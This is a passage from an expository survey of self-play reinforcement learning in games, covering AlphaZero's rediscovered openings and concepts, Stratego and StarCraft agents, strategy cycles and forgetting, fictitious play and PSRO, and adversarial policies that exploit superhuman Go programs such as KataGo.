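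Silver and colleagues report when each of five human joseki first occurred in self-play. These times do not show when the program began to play each sequence regularly, because a short sequence may occur once by chance long before that.

AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from human students. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the board, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them much later. This may be because people see a ladder as a simple repeating pattern, while the program had to learn that a distant stone can change the result.

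Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. They suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a qualitatively different strategy. However, the human-trained network had learned from amateur games, so its defeat does not show that the self-taught program had improved on the best human strategy. Stronger evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. (Superhuman Go programs still have exploitable weaknesses, which a later section describes.)

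The most famous surprising move in Go came from the earlier AlphaGo, which first learned from human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero* that move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol overturned hundreds of years of thinking. So a program evidently does not have to start from random play to find such moves.

### AlphaZero's openings

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero independently found the 12 chess openings people play most often, and played each of them frequently at some stage of its training.

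McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared its changing preferences with five centuries of recorded games. They measured the variety of White's first moves by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of move i. The number 2^H gives a more intuitive measure, since it is the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

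| First moves by White | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million training steps (three runs) | 2.76, 2.81, 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0, 8.1 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

People began with one dominant first move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, and gradually added others, while AlphaZero began with all 20 legal moves and narrowed them down. The final figures are not directly comparable, because AlphaZero's training games included deliberate randomness, which gave every move some chance of being played. The early human figure also comes from only 135 games. But the two clearly changed in opposite directions, which suggests that a program can arrive at similar moves without repeating the history of human discovery.

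Chance also affected which opening each run favoured. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, Black can reply with the Berlin defence or with an older pawn move. People long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until the world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, advocated it. After a million steps, two of four AlphaZero runs gave the Berlin probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave the older move 89% and 86%. McGrath and colleagues write that chess theory shows no major difference between the replies, but someone who had seen only one of the first two runs might have concluded that self-play had proved the Berlin superior.

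### Sacrifices, and what they were new to

AlphaZero made surprising sacrifices early in its chess games, and the benefits took many moves to appear. Silver and colleagues write that it seemed to place less value on material, the total worth of a player's pieces. In the 2018 evaluation, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a leading conventional chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

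McGrath and colleagues' measurements complicate this. They predicted the network's evaluation v of a position from the difference in the number of each kind of piece:

v ≈ tanh(w·d + b)

where d lists the differences, w the weight on each piece, and b is a constant. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled near the values that beginners learn. So on average AlphaZero valued the pieces conventionally. When the researchers predicted v from broader concepts, king safety, threats and the mobility of the pieces all contributed as well. The sacrifices therefore probably reflect the importance of these other features in particular positions, and not a general disregard for material.

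The style was also newer for computers than for people. Human players had long known that a sacrifice could bring lasting pressure, but programs that relied on handmade rules had seldom played this way. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied thousands of AlphaZero's games with Natasha Regan, compared this to finding "the secret notebooks of some great player from the past". Former world champion Garry Kasparov said that its dynamic style was much like his own.

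AlphaZero's play departed more clearly from human knowledge in shogi. Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major titles, said that some of its moves, such as bringing the king to the centre of the board, went against shogi theory. The moves looked dangerous to a human, but AlphaZero kept control of the game.

### When chess concepts appear

A program might play like a grandmaster without representing the game in anything like a grandmaster's terms. To investigate this, McGrath and colleagues looked inside the network at different stages of training. They took positions from human games and recorded the activations z, the numbers that each layer of the network computes. They then tried to predict a human concept c, such as king safety, by a weighted sum:

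ĉ = w·z + b

If the prediction is accurate on positions not used to fit the weights, that layer contains information about the concept in an easily readable form. An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an r² of 0 means the prediction is no better than always guessing the average.

Many concepts became easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. By 64,000 steps, the researchers could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position from the network's later layers with an r² above 0.75. They could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network had learned to look at least one move ahead without search.

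The concepts emerged in a rough order. The value of material began to matter between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and recognisable openings followed between 25,000 and 60,000. The standard king's-pawn opening went from rare to common within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. This fits the slow-then-fast pattern in the earlier ramp example, although McGrath and colleagues note that the timing would shift if they updated the players in the training games more or less often.

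Kramnik noticed a similar order before seeing the measurements, when he reviewed samples of 100 games between successive versions of the program. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it evaluated material better. He also thought the version at 64,000 steps handled king safety better, and the one at 128,000 was better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

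A second training run produced a very similar pattern of concepts, but the preferred reply to the Ruy Lopez varied from run to run. Broad skills that almost any strong player needs may therefore be more predictable than the choice between two equally good moves.

The method's predictions show only a correlation, so a concept may be readable from the network without affecting its moves. The researchers also chose the concepts in advance, so they could find rediscoveries of known ideas but would miss ideas that have no human name.

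### Can people learn what the programs found?

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond human chess knowledge, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and became better at solving similar ones.

This is good evidence that people can learn at least some of the program's knowledge, since the players were already among the best in the world. But four people are too few to show how much a typical grandmaster would gain. Solving selected positions is also easier than recognising during a game that an unfamiliar idea applies.

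In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, the quality of the players' decisions stayed fairly level for 66 years, then started to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017.

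Players also tried more novel moves, which Shin and colleagues define as moves not previously observed, and tried them earlier in the game. Novel moves were on average worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but afterwards they became associated with better decisions.

The change in human play may mean that professionals learned to find good new moves for themselves, or that they were playing moves that programs had shown them. A program's move would count as novel the first time a human copied it, because it was missing from the record of human games. It would also score well when another strong program judged it. Shin and colleagues therefore write cautiously that the programs "may have prompted" players to abandon traditional strategies.

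### Teams in video games

In two-player board games, a reward for winning was enough. Team video games last for thousands of steps, and it is hard to tell which player's actions led to a win, so researchers used more detailed rewards.

DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents played in teams in a 3D arena. Each agent learned from an internal reward that assigned different weights to events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. A training procedure set these weights by keeping and altering the ones that helped agents win. The agents learned to guard their own base, follow a teammate, and wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. Human players already used all three strategies, but the agents rediscovered them without rewards that specified any of them.

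OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, used a reward that people had designed in much more detail. Besides winning, it counted gold, experience, kills, deaths and destroyed buildings, among other things. To encourage cooperation, OpenAI blended each agent's own reward rᵢ with the team's average r̄:

rᵢ′ = (1 − τ)rᵢ + τr̄

In OpenAI Five's training, the parameter τ set how much the five agents shared their rewards. With τ = 0, each agent was rewarded only for its own success, and with τ = 1, all five shared equally. Agents were rewarded directly for collecting gold, so that was not an emergent skill. The way the team divided the gold is a better candidate. OpenAI Five let its support characters collect a good deal of gold and experience early in the game, whereas human teams usually gave other characters priority. The shared reward encouraged agents to help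 a teammate but did not specify which one.

### Stratego and other games of hidden information

Recent self-play systems have also surpassed people at games with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, by Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), describes an agent for a strategy game in which armies compete on a partly hidden map. The agent was rewarded only for winning. After training for seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Such scores measure an agent's strength, but they are weak evidence that it has found new strategies, because it could win by executing familiar ones more accurately.

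More is known about how a program's style differs from people's in the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's Flag, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presented DeepNash as the first program to play Stratego at a human-expert level. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that DeepNash ranked third on the Gravon website. However, few leading players still used the site. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

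Ataraxos, which succeeded DeepNash as the leading Stratego program, is clearly superhuman. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a strategy that he knew would not adapt to him. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 and took about 160 million games, compared with an estimated $3 million or more and 5.5 billion games for DeepNash.

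One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them, both by self-play. During a match, a third network guessed the opponent's hidden pieces, and a search used these guesses to improve each move. The training updates started large and became smaller, and a changing penalty discouraged the policies from becoming too predictable too soon. Sokota and colleagues explain that these measures reduce the cycling between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, that hidden information tends to cause.

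Players who studied Ataraxos noticed several differences from top human play:

- **Setup:** it more often placed valuable pieces near the front, Bombs in the forward rows, and the Flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend.
- **Scouts:** it kept more of these weak but fast-moving pieces until late in the game.
- **Draws:** it was more willing to accept a draw in the opening when continuing would probably have cost it.
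- **Concealment:** its movements gave away less about the identity of its pieces. (Its bluffs belong to a later section.)

Most of these are changes in emphasis, since people also use aggressive setups and save their Scouts. These changes resemble the backgammon split more than AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequence. The evidence comes mainly from players' impressions, without counts of how often top human players do the same things.

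The unpredictable setups had some help from the training objective. In simplified form, the setup network maximised

E[result] + αH(setup)

where H is the entropy of its arrangements and α is a weight that shrank during training. The second term rewards variety directly. Unpredictability is useful in Stratego anyway, because an opponent who can guess a setup can attack it, so the network might have learned to vary its setups without this term. But it is not a clean example of an unrewarded skill.

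When it was losing, Ataraxos also stalled and harassed its opponents more persistently than people do. Some players consider these tactics rude, so humans may have known of them but avoided them out of courtesy. A program rewarded only for the result is not penalized for rudeness.

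## When does competition stop producing new skills?

Competition often stops producing new skills while the players are still weak, although the best Go and Stratego programs kept improving over millions of games. The agents may cycle through the same strategies or forget how to beat old opponents. One side may become so strong that the other gets no useful signal to learn from. Both sides may also have learned everything the environment rewards.

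Win rates alone cannot distinguish these cases. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller faced this problem in 1995 when they studied simulated pursuers and evaders that evolved against each other, so they tested current agents against their opponents' ancestors. If current pursuers catch the evaders of generation 100 more often than the pursuers of that generation did, the pursuers have improved. If they catch those evaders less often, they have lost an ability, even if they still do well against current evaders. Sun and colleagues note that Dawkins and Krebs had similarly argued that animal predators need not catch more prey as an arms race proceeds, because the prey are improving too.

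### Separating skill from cycles

Most games reward general skill but also contain some strategies that happen to counter others. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that these two parts can always be separated when both players choose from the same set of policies. The margin by which policy v beats policy w is

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

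Here f(v) is v's average margin against all the policies, which serves as its skill rating. The remainder c is the cyclic part, which averages to zero for every policy.

Suppose there are three policies, where A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3, and A and C draw. If we count each policy's draw with itself, A's average margin is (0 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1.

| Match | Actual margin | Margin predicted by skill | Remainder |
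|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A against C | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The remainder is rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2. A rating list would correctly put A first but would not show that C does unexpectedly well against A.

The split depends on which policies the average includes. If a fourth policy is an exact copy of C, the ratings of A and B both become 0.75, although A still beats B by 3. The split also depends on having seen enough policies. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who had seen only rock and paper would have no reason to suspect a cycle and would conclude that paper was better.

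In a game with no cyclic part, an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones, so self-play works well. In a purely cyclic game, getting better against one opponent means getting worse against another. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which each policy is a point (v₁, v₂) in a disc and v beats w by v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. Even if an agent takes only very small steps to improve its result against its current copy, it will circle the centre of the disc forever. It always beats the version from a moment ago, so it appears to be making progress, but it only draws with the version from half a turn ago and loses to the one from three-quarters of a turn ago.

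### Forgetting

An agent can also return to old strategies in a game without cycles. If nobody has tried a certain attack for a long time, training no longer reinforces the defence against it, and further updates to the network may erase that defence, so that the attack works again. Leibo and colleagues warn that such forgetting can let long-extinct traits reappear. They add that some forgetting does no harm, as when AlphaGo Zero dropped familiar corner sequences in favour of others it had found.

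Some of the best measurements come from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases, and each sees only part of what the other is doing. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. It rated the agents on the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of games, and recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

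| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, with harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent trained by plain self-play had a high rating, but on average it was slightly more likely to lose than to win against the earlier version of itself that it did worst against. Adding past opponents to training largely fixed this without lowering the rating. But this measure cannot fully separate forgetting from cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that has just moved from rock to paper will lose to an old version that threw scissors, even if it has forgotten nothing.

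### Unequal opponents and exhausted games

An agent learns little from opponents it nearly always beats or nearly always loses to. Balduzzi and colleagues show this for games that Elo ratings describe well. These games have no cycles, so in principle an agent could learn the best policy by training against any fixed opponent. But the learning gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. A rating difference of 400 points reduces the gradient to a third of its value in an even match, and a difference of 800 points reduces it to 4%.

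Self-play helps less with such gaps when the two sides have different jobs, because one job may be easier to learn. Gavin and Bronz trained net-carrying drones to catch another drone, and they dealt with this problem by training one side at a time. When a side performed well enough against all the opponents saved so far, they saved a copy of its policy and switched to training the other side. This gives the losing side time to catch up, but it cannot help if the rules make that side's task impossible.

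Competition can also stop producing new skills when players have no better strategies left to find. Leibo and colleagues expect training in games with few strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw.

Players can reach an equilibrium without discovering everything in the game. Balduzzi and colleagues imagine a complicated game with an added move that lets either player force a draw. Always using this move is an equilibrium policy that is trivial to find, so a learner could stop there without discovering any of the original game's strategies and counter-strategies. A plateau is also weak evidence that no new skills remain, because skills can appear after it ends. In hide-and-seek, box surfing appeared only after a long plateau.

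### The spinning top

Self-play has produced superhuman players of several complicated games, even though strategies in such games can beat one another in cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They describe a game as a figure in which height represents a policy's skill, and the figure is wider where more policies beat one another in cycles. They propose that for games people enjoy playing, this figure looks like a spinning top. It is narrow at the bottom because few policies lose to everything, wide in the middle because many mediocre styles counter one another, and narrow again near the top, where skill matters more than style.

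In a simplified version of the theory, policies fall into layers, and every policy in one layer beats every policy in the layers below. If a layer consists of three openings that form a cycle, an agent that only has to beat the latest opening can go round the cycle forever. An agent that has to beat all three must find a policy from a higher layer. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that requiring an agent to beat a whole population of opponents takes it to the top layer if the population is at least as large as the widest layer the agent has to pass through. An agent that starts higher up, for instance by imitating people, may need fewer opponents because the layers there are narrower.

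The middle of the spinning top can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. Each policy uses its early moves to encode an identification number. Once both players have read each other's number, they look up who is supposed to win and play accordingly. Such policies can produce any table of wins and losses, including one that forms an enormous cycle. The researchers acknowledge that nobody would play Go this way. But no population could cover a layer this wide, so the theory explains successful training only if learning agents avoid most of it.

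The evidence comes from nine games: noughts and crosses, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, small versions of Go, Hex and Quoridor, and StarCraft II. For each board game, the researchers created about 1,000 players from standard search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. In all nine games, the cyclic groups were largest at intermediate skill levels.

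They also simulated training, repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Almost all populations above a critical size reached the strongest players.

This supports the spinning top as a description of simple board games, but 1,000 players are a tiny sample when even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 distinct policies. The StarCraft result is weaker evidence because those players came from AlphaStar's training, in which each learned to beat its predecessors. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that this probably distorted the shape.

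Some games do not fit the theory at all. In the disc game, no population was large enough to prevent cycling. In Blotto, where players secretly divide a budget among several areas and the higher bid wins each one, the cyclic groups kept growing as skill increased. A three-card version of poker looked similar to Blotto, which suggests the theory should be applied with some caution to games with hidden information. The theory also assumes two players, a zero-sum game and deterministic outcomes.

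### Training against the past

The simplest remedy for cycling and forgetting is to save copies of the agent during training and use them as opponents. Sun and colleagues report that Nolfi and colleagues reduced cycling in coevolution by testing each policy against all its predecessors' opponents. A related method reduced cycles by 77% among evolved programs in the game Core War, which a later section describes. Saving copies takes few resources, but the agent spends some games on opponents it can no longer learn from. The method is also not guaranteed to work in general, because an agent that beats every saved version may still lose to a strategy that none of them used.

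Fictitious self-play is a more precise version in which the agent learns, at each step, a best response to an equal mixture of all its past policies. Vinyals and colleagues explain that this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win with rock pays two coins and any other win pays one. The equilibrium is to throw paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. An agent that responds only to the latest throw will play all three equally often, because the larger payoff does not change which shape beats which. An agent that responds to the whole history, and changes shape whenever two are equally good, settles into a repeating cycle of two rocks, four papers and two scissors, so the proportions in its history approach the equilibrium.

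The guarantee applies to the whole history of policies, but the newest policy may still cycle. To benefit from the guarantee, a player has to choose at random among the saved policies or train another network to imitate the mixture. The method is also slow. In the StarCraft comparison, agents that trained equally against all past versions had the lowest rating because many of their games were against opponents they nearly always beat.

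Prioritised fictitious self-play wastes fewer games. If x is the agent's win rate against a saved opponent, it meets that opponent with a probability proportional to a weight such as (1 − x)² or x(1 − x). Suppose there are three opponents:

| Win rate against opponent | Share of games with weight (1 − x)² | Share of games with weight x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 10% |
| 70% | 20% | 42% |
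| 40% | 80% | 48% |

The first weight concentrates on the hardest opponents, and the second favours evenly matched ones. The convergence guarantee is for equal weights and doesn't automatically extend to either of these.

Gavin and Bronz compared this method with plain self-play in a simulated drone chase. Their version of the method used the latest opponent in half the games and saved opponents, weighted by difficulty, in the rest. The resulting pursuers caught the hardest evader in 88.4% of episodes, compared with 22.5% for pursuers trained by plain self-play. This evader came from the same training run as the more successful pursuers, which may have given them an advantage. But they also caught the evader from plain self-play more often, in 93.3% of episodes compared with 50.9%.

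Pursuers that trained only against a fixed, hand-programmed evader caught it 65.2% of the time but the hardest evader only 3.5% of the time.

### Response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) also train against a mixture of past policies, but calculate which mixture to use. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method roughly as follows:

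1. Play the saved policies of each side against those of the other, and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to calculate a mixture of policies for each side, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy for each side as an approximate best response to the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the table and repeat.

The "oracle" is whatever learning method carries out step 3. Several other methods are special cases. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives repeated best responses, equal weights give fictitious play, and weights from a Nash equilibrium give an older method called double oracle.

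With exact best responses, double oracle reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. It keeps adding policies to the table as long as a new one can beat the current mixture. This process must end because a finite game has a finite number of policies, and the final mixture is an equilibrium because no policy can beat it. In the worst case, the table has to include every policy, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

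Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so the guarantee is weaker in practice. Each new policy may also have to relearn the basics from scratch. Lanctot and colleagues therefore developed a faster version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel, each using slightly outdated copies of the others. Researchers are still trying to reduce the amount of experience required, for example in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

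Balduzzi and colleagues point out that training against the equilibrium mixture can stop too early. Once the population contains rock, paper and scissors, no policy can beat the right mixture of them, even if better versions of each remain undiscovered. They instead train each policy in the mixture only against the opponents it already beats or draws with, because training rock to beat paper would make it more like scissors and so reduce the variety of the population. However, the method may fill the population with specialists that each exploit one opponent.

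In a Blotto game with ten coins and three areas, their method produced the strongest population, and the final self-play agent did worst. But the full population of self-play agents slightly outperformed the one trained against the equilibrium. In this game, keeping old policies apparently mattered more than calculating the ideal mixture of them.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar combined past opponents with agents trained specifically to find weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues call this league training. (The racing drones described earlier used a simpler league, without such specialists.) The league had three kinds of agent:

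- **Main agents**, one for each of the game's three races, were the ones meant to play well. They played 35% of their games by self-play and 50% against past members of the league, chosen by difficulty. The other 15% were against old main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters.
- **Main exploiters** trained only against the main agents. When one could beat all three in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, a copy joined the league and the exploiter started again from a policy that imitated human players.
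- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that beat the whole league. They too sometimes started again after adding a copy of themselves.

An exploiter does not need to be a good all-round player. If it finds a crude early attack that beats a main agent, its saved copy keeps that attack in the league until the main agent learns to defend against it. Restarting the exploiters makes them more likely to find other weaknesses.

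In the simplified tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the original agent. In the full league, an equilibrium mixture of all the saved players consisted mostly of recent ones, which suggests that training did not keep returning to earlier strategies. The final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

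The league succeeded without a proof that it converges, and training it took a lot of computing. Nine of the twelve learning agents were exploiters, and each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised processors. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to use a similar league with far less computing. The system generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from it at 1/30.

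The league also relied heavily on human play. Without any human data, a simplified AlphaStar had a rating of 149, while the game's built-in "very easy" opponent had 418. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, and is extremely unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to use them well.

### Why guarantees weaken with more players

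In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is safe against any opponent. This isn't true with three players, even if the game is zero-sum. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that person pays each of them a coin. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them always choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one coin per round.

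Everyone choosing heads is also an equilibrium, as is everyone choosing tails. A player trained in the first will lose two coins every round to two players trained in the second. Lanctot and colleagues warn that with more than two players, responses to an equilibrium can overfit to it. The agents in such a game may each have learned well and still play badly with agents they didn't train with.

Equilibria are also harder to calculate outside two-player zero-sum games. An equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game can be found in time polynomial in the number of policies, but no polynomial-time method is known for two-player games in general. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game becomes one with the addition of a player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total.

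The table in PSRO grows quickly too. With K policies for each of n players, it has K^n entries, so 20 policies each means 400 entries for two players and 160,000 for four. Fictitious play still converges in some games with many players, including those in which everyone receives the same reward. Four-drone races and simulated traffic are not among these games, so researchers have to test for cycles and forgetting instead of relying on a proof of convergence.

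## Do the skills survive outside the contest that produced them?

Agents often lose a skill when the task changes. The hide-and-seek players built good forts, for example, but this gave them no advantage in learning to build a shelter around a cylinder. More surprisingly, a skill can also fail when only the opponent changes. Some racing drones avoided their training partners almost perfectly but often crashed when racing copies of themselves. Superhuman Go programs have lost to an opponent that an amateur can beat.

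Researchers look for such failures by freezing one policy, called the victim, and training a new agent to beat it. They call the new agent an adversary and its policy an adversarial policy.

### A blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked the simulated humanoids that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps against old versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and its reward depended only on the game's result.

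Freezing the victim makes the adversary's task much simpler. If T(s, a, b) is the next state when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b, the adversary faces

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, π(s))

where π is the victim's policy. The victim is now a fixed part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning can solve the problem. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

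The adversarial blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner then fell over, even though the two never touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "blinded" the runner by replacing its observations of the blocker with a typical starting position.

| Blocker | Blocker's win rate when the runner can see it | When the runner is blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
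| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner to its opponent made it do worse against the ordinary blocker but protected it almost completely against the adversary. The adversary therefore won because of how its posture affected the runner's network, not by physically blocking the runner.

A limp blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone did not produce this effect. The adversary had to find particular postures that confused the runner. The evidence from the penalty shoot-out is less clear. The adversarial goalkeeper also won without standing up, but limp and random goalkeepers sometimes won 30% to 50% of games.

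In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The rules also helped the adversary, because Gleave and colleagues counted a fall without contact as a loss, whereas Bansal and colleagues had counted it as a draw.

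Adversaries did much worse against four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the victim observes fewer numbers describing its opponent's joints (15 instead of 24), which gives the adversary less to manipulate. But four legs also make a wrestler harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

The humanoids were clumsy, and a more capable victim might have been harder to confuse. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this possibility in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Its strength depends partly on its number of visits, roughly how many positions it examines before each move.

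The adversary used a similar search, but predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own network, without access to that network's weights. The adversary started from random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before moving on to stronger ones.

The first successful adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The rules used in computer Go count every stone left on the board as alive, so KataGo could lose a large territory because of a few doomed enemy stones it had not captured. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while this could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

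Repeating the attack on the patched program exposed a more serious weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new adversary forms a group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds the ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but fails to do so. Its network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

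The attack also worked against the unpatched program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best humans. More search helps, but it is not a practical defence, because at 10 million visits a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

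The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals and amateurs, but human amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle is hard to reconcile with the spinning-top theory, whose simplified version would have to put the adversary, KataGo and the amateurs in the same layer of skill. The theory may fit players who try to play well in general better than it fits players trained to defeat one opponent.

People can learn the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

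In an ordinary contest in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to win an official game against KataGo, but he received a two-stone head start, as 천 (2026) reports in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. His win is weak evidence of a blind spot, because the extra stones offset some of KataGo's advantage in normal play.

### Measuring exploitability

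Exploitability is the amount by which a policy's worst possible opponent can push its average reward below the value of the game, which is what it would receive at a Nash equilibrium. For a policy π in a two-player zero-sum game with value v,

exploitability(π) = v − min J(π, π′)

where the minimum is over every possible opponent π′. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, v = 0. Suppose a player throws rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. The most damaging opponent always throws paper, winning 40% of rounds and losing 30%, so the player's exploitability is 0.1 coins per round. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, but beats every opponent who always throws scissors. A player can therefore have a perfect record against one set of opponents and still be as exploitable as possible.

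Nobody can check every opponent in Go, but an adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. At 10 million visits the bound is 0.44. A failed attack provides much less information, because a better adversary might succeed.

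A replica of AlphaZero had the same problem as KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to beat the replica in 90% of games when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

### Why self-play misses these positions

Self-play trains a policy on the positions that it and its recent copies reach. If they rarely reach some kind of position, a bad mistake there has almost no effect on the training results.

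In a hypothetical example, a dangerous position occurs in one self-play game in 100,000, and the side in danger loses 95% of those games. Learning to handle the position would give that side an even chance and raise its average reward in those games from −0.9 to 0, but it would raise the average over all games by at most 0.000009. A million games would contain only about ten examples to learn from, and the correct defence might not appear in any of them.

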